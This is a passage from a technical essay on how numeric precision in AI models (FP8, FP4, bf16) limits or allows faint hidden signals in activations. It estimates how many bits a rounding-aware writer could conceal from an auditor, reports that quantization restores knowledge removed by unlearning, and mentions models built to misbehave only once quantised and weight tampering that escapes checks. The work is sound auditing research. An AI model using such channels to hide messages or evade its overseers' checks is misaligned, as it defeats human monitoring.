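½ log₂(1.077) ≈ 0.053 bits per number

4,096 × 0.053 ≈ 220 bits

This is far less than 8,900 bits, but it isn't zero, because some numbers lie close to the boundary between two FP8 values. For example, 1.06 rounds down to 1, but adding 0.01 makes it 1.07, which rounds up to 1.125. If the numbers are spread evenly, about 16 per cent of them, or 650 of the 4,096, are within 0.01 of a boundary.

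The 220-bit estimate may be too low because Shannon's formula treats rounding error as noise that the writer can't predict. A writer that knows the activation can tell which 650 numbers are near a boundary and choose which way each one rounds. With a suitable code, it can send nearly one bit per number, even if the reader doesn't know which numbers those are. That gives about 650 bits with no shift larger than 0.01. If the writer can move some numbers further while keeping the signal's average power the same, the total rises to about 2,200 bits. A real layer probably can't predict rounding this well, but 220 bits is still not a guaranteed limit.

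The formula can also overestimate. If every number is already an exact FP8 value before the writer adds its signal, a shift of 0.01 never reaches a rounding boundary, so rounding removes the signal completely.

*Stochastic rounding* removes most of the writer's advantage. It rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so 1.01 becomes 1.125 about 8 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise. This doubles the average error power, and the formula then gives about 110 bits. But an auditor can then recompute the activation exactly only if the operator records the random numbers.

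### Behaviour that changes with precision

Lower precision can also bring back behaviour that a developer thought was gone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied *unlearning*, which trains a model to forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books. Models trained with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83 per cent, but rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

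The researchers' explanation is that unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. They illustrate this with a group of weights whose largest value is 200. In a 4-bit format the steps are 25 wide, so if unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 6, both values round to zero and the change disappears. In an 8-bit format the steps are about 1.6 wide, so the two values remain different.

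The results support this explanation. One unlearning method reduced a model's score for reproducing passages from the Harry Potter books from 99.8 to 13.0, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 75.6. The same rounding raised the model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep from 33.7 to 51.3. Rounding therefore undid the side effects of unlearning as well as its intended effect.

In this case the low-order part of the weights contained the changes that suppressed the forbidden knowledge, not the knowledge itself. An auditor who uses coarser weights to remove a hidden code could therefore also remove safety training that relied on small changes. To fix this, the researchers made larger changes to selected parts of the model. This largely prevented the recovery of text from the books, but in one version it reduced the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

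Sarkar and colleagues found instead that converting a 7-billion-parameter model to 8-bit integers initially left it unable to solve any of the school maths problems they used. Further training restored only some of its ability. Researchers have also built models to behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantised.

An auditor therefore has to test the exact version that people will use. Checking that version is easier when anyone can repeat the conversion and get the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) finds that, in a common 4-bit format, tampering with 0.02 to 0.2 per cent of the weights can go unnoticed if the checker has to tolerate innocent differences between computers. In a model with 8 billion such weights, that is 1.6 million to 16 million weights.

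### Current formats and their costs

Large models now commonly combine several numerical formats. DeepSeek-V4 divides part of each layer's work among specialised subnetworks called experts, which receive activations in FP8 and return results in bf16. In the Qwen model that Cankaya emulated, the GPU adds up products in 32 bits, then rounds each result to bf16 before storing it. It also computes the normalisation in 32 bits.

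If layers read only FP8 copies of a bf16 residual stream, no single copy keeps all the low-order bits. But each layer rescales the stream differently before rounding, so the rounding errors differ between copies, and several layers together could recover more of a faint signal than any one could alone.

Research is now moving to 4-bit formats. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) uses them in pretraining for attention and the optimiser, which updates the weights, as well as for the main matrix multiplications. A 4-bit floating-point number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Small blocks of numbers share a scale factor to cover a wider range. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16, and the industry standard MXFP4 uses blocks of 32.

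If the largest number in a block is 2, the scale factor is 1/3, and the available values near 1 are 1 and 1.33. With steps that wide, Shannon's formula gives only about 30 bits for the signal in the running example. A writer that could predict the rounding might again exceed that number.

The loss of accuracy grows quickly as the number of bits falls. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues found in 2022 that training in FP8 could match 16-bit results for language models of up to 175 billion parameters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that simple rounding of weights to 4 bits can reduce accuracy much more. Before any unlearning, one model scored 66.9 on questions about material related to the books. Its score fell to 65.7 with 8-bit weights and 50.5 with 4-bit weights.

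Activations are usually harder to round than weights. Weights stay fixed, so software can work out in advance how best to round them, but activations change with every input and can contain very large values. Suppose one number in an NVFP4 block is 1,000 and the other 15 are about 1. To fit 1,000 into the format, the scale factor has to be about 167. The smallest positive value the block can represent is then about 83, so the other 15 numbers all round to zero.

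An 8-bit integer format with one scale factor for the whole activation would do even more damage. Its steps would be about 8 wide, so the other 4,095 numbers would all become zero. FP8 preserves the same activation much better, because its exponent bits give small numbers smaller steps.

Rounding this coarse would remove a faint signal from the affected numbers, but it would also remove other information they contain. Developers therefore tend to keep the most sensitive parts of a model in a wider format. *Diagnosing FP4 inference* (2026) analyses which layers and components are most sensitive to NVFP4 and MXFP4. A faint signal could pass with little damage through any part that stays in 16 bits.
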